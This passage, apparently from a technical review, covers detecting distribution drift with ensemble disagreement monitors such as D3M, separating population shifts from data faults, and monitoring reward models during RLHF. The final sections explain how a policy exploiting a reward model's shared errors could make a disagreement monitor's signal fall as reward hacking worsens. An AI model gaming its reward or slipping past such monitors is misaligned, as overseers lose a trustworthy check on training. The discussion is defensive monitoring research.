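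The reported D3M rates come only from runs whose false-alarm rate on new data of the familiar kind was below 10%. The researchers kept training new monitors until they had ten such runs per setting. A developer could apply the same check before deployment, but might have to train several monitors to find one that passes. The researchers also chose settings partly for their detection rate on harmful shifts, which a developer can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

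D3M's results varied widely between runs on small batches. With 20 heart-disease records, its average detection rate was 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With 200 inputs, it detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three tasks. D3M raised few false alarms on the later hospital records, where the model had not become worse.

### Whether the disagreement itself is needed

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the main evidence for monitoring with ensembles. It compared ensembles of ten networks with several single-network methods on images, text and advertising data. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the inputs moved further from the training data, but ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Calibrating a network on familiar data didn't keep it calibrated under larger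 shifts. Two methods that treated only the last layer as uncertain did worse than an ordinary network on shifted images and on text. That last result is a concern for D3M, although D3M's alarm depends on how disagreement changes and doesn't require calibrated estimates.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) later questioned whether disagreement is the reason ensembles do well. They confirmed that members disagree more on shifted images. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, they found almost the same amount of disagreement on both. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

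A larger single network could also match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such benefit from doubling a network's width, perhaps because their wider networks were still less accurate than the ensemble. Abe and colleagues instead compared models of similar accuracy.

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It attributes the ensembles' advantage to members making different mistakes about which inputs are unfamiliar, so combining their results improves detection.

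These results suggest that a classifier trained to match only its ensemble's average prediction could still be good at detecting drift. For a reward model, the equivalent of confidence is the probability that one response is preferred to another, as implied by the gap between their scores. But on inputs outside its transfer set, a student's confidence can be wrong, as can its estimate of the ensemble's spread.

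### Alarms for batches and penalties for single responses

A monitor can use much noisier estimates than a reward penalty can, because it averages them over a batch. Suppose a student's disagreement estimates are normally distributed across responses with a standard deviation of 1, and drift raises their average by 0.3. A drifted response gets a higher estimate than a familiar one only 58% of the time, so a penalty would often fall on the wrong response. But the average over 200 responses has a standard error of 0.07, so a rise of 0.3 is easy to detect.

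Unlike a penalty, a monitor can work even if the spread is the wrong size. If compression halves every estimate, it also halves the reference values, so the monitor flags the same batches.

Averaging can't help if the student's estimates don't rise on new inputs. It also hides rare problems. If 2% of responses exploit the reward model and their estimates are one standard deviation higher than usual, the batch average rises by 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that at three standard errors would take about 22,500 responses. A batch alarm is therefore better suited to detecting a gradual change in most responses than the first few that exploit the reward model.

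### Population changes and data faults

An alarm doesn't show what has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. Its example is a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers are listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. A database error that replaces some customers' activity with zeros would also lower recorded listening, but without changing their risk of cancelling.

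Two standard ways of estimating performance without new labels each assume one of these causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled customers who resemble the current ones, which suits a population change. Optimal transport matches current records to old ones and keeps the old labels, which suits a data fault. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1:

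| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database error | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Choosing the wrong cause, or using either method when both causes were present, gave a worse estimate than assuming that nothing had happened. Leest and colleagues propose using records from the data pipeline, such as failed database joins, to identify faults. Engineers can then reproduce the faults on old labelled data and measure their effect.

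The same test would work for reward models. If a software update started cutting off the ends of long responses, disagreement might rise as it would after a change in the policy. Developers could cut off the responses in their labelled comparisons in the same way and measure how much accuracy falls. If the fault explains the drop in accuracy, they should repair the software instead of retraining the reward model.

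### Monitoring a reward model during policy training

In RLHF, the reward model's inputs drift because training changes the policy that generates them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking score distributions and disagreement among verifiers as this happens. No published study appears to have run a label-free disagreement alarm on a reward model during policy training.

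The closest work either uses labels or corrects the reward model without waiting for a sign of drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's rewards with an answer key over 100 training steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy was not gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks.

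*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses. If the adaptation gives old and new responses similar features in the reward model, it could weaken a disagreement monitor. Similar training weakened Rosenfeld and Garg's bound.

To adapt D3M, developers could treat "which of these two responses is better?" as the classification task and take the reference batches from the starting policy. If both responses in a pair come from the current policy, disagreement could rise merely because the responses have become more alike. If they instead pair each new response with a fixed older one, a policy that exploits a shared error could produce responses that score higher than the old ones by a growing margin on every alternative head, and disagreement would fall as the hacking got worse.

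Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely. With 50 independent checks at α = 10%, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Setting α to 0.2% reduces that chance to about 10%, but the threshold's position would then be quite uncertain because only two of D3M's 1,000 reference values would lie above it.

RLHF creates a more basic problem. Rosenfeld and Garg justify their assumption partly by noting that nobody chooses the new inputs to make the deployed model fail, but RLHF does something close to this, and a disagreement penalty adds pressure toward overrated responses on which the alternatives agree. Developers could reduce this pressure by keeping the monitor's alternatives separate from the models that supply the reward, and by having people label a small random sample of responses even when the monitor detects no drift.
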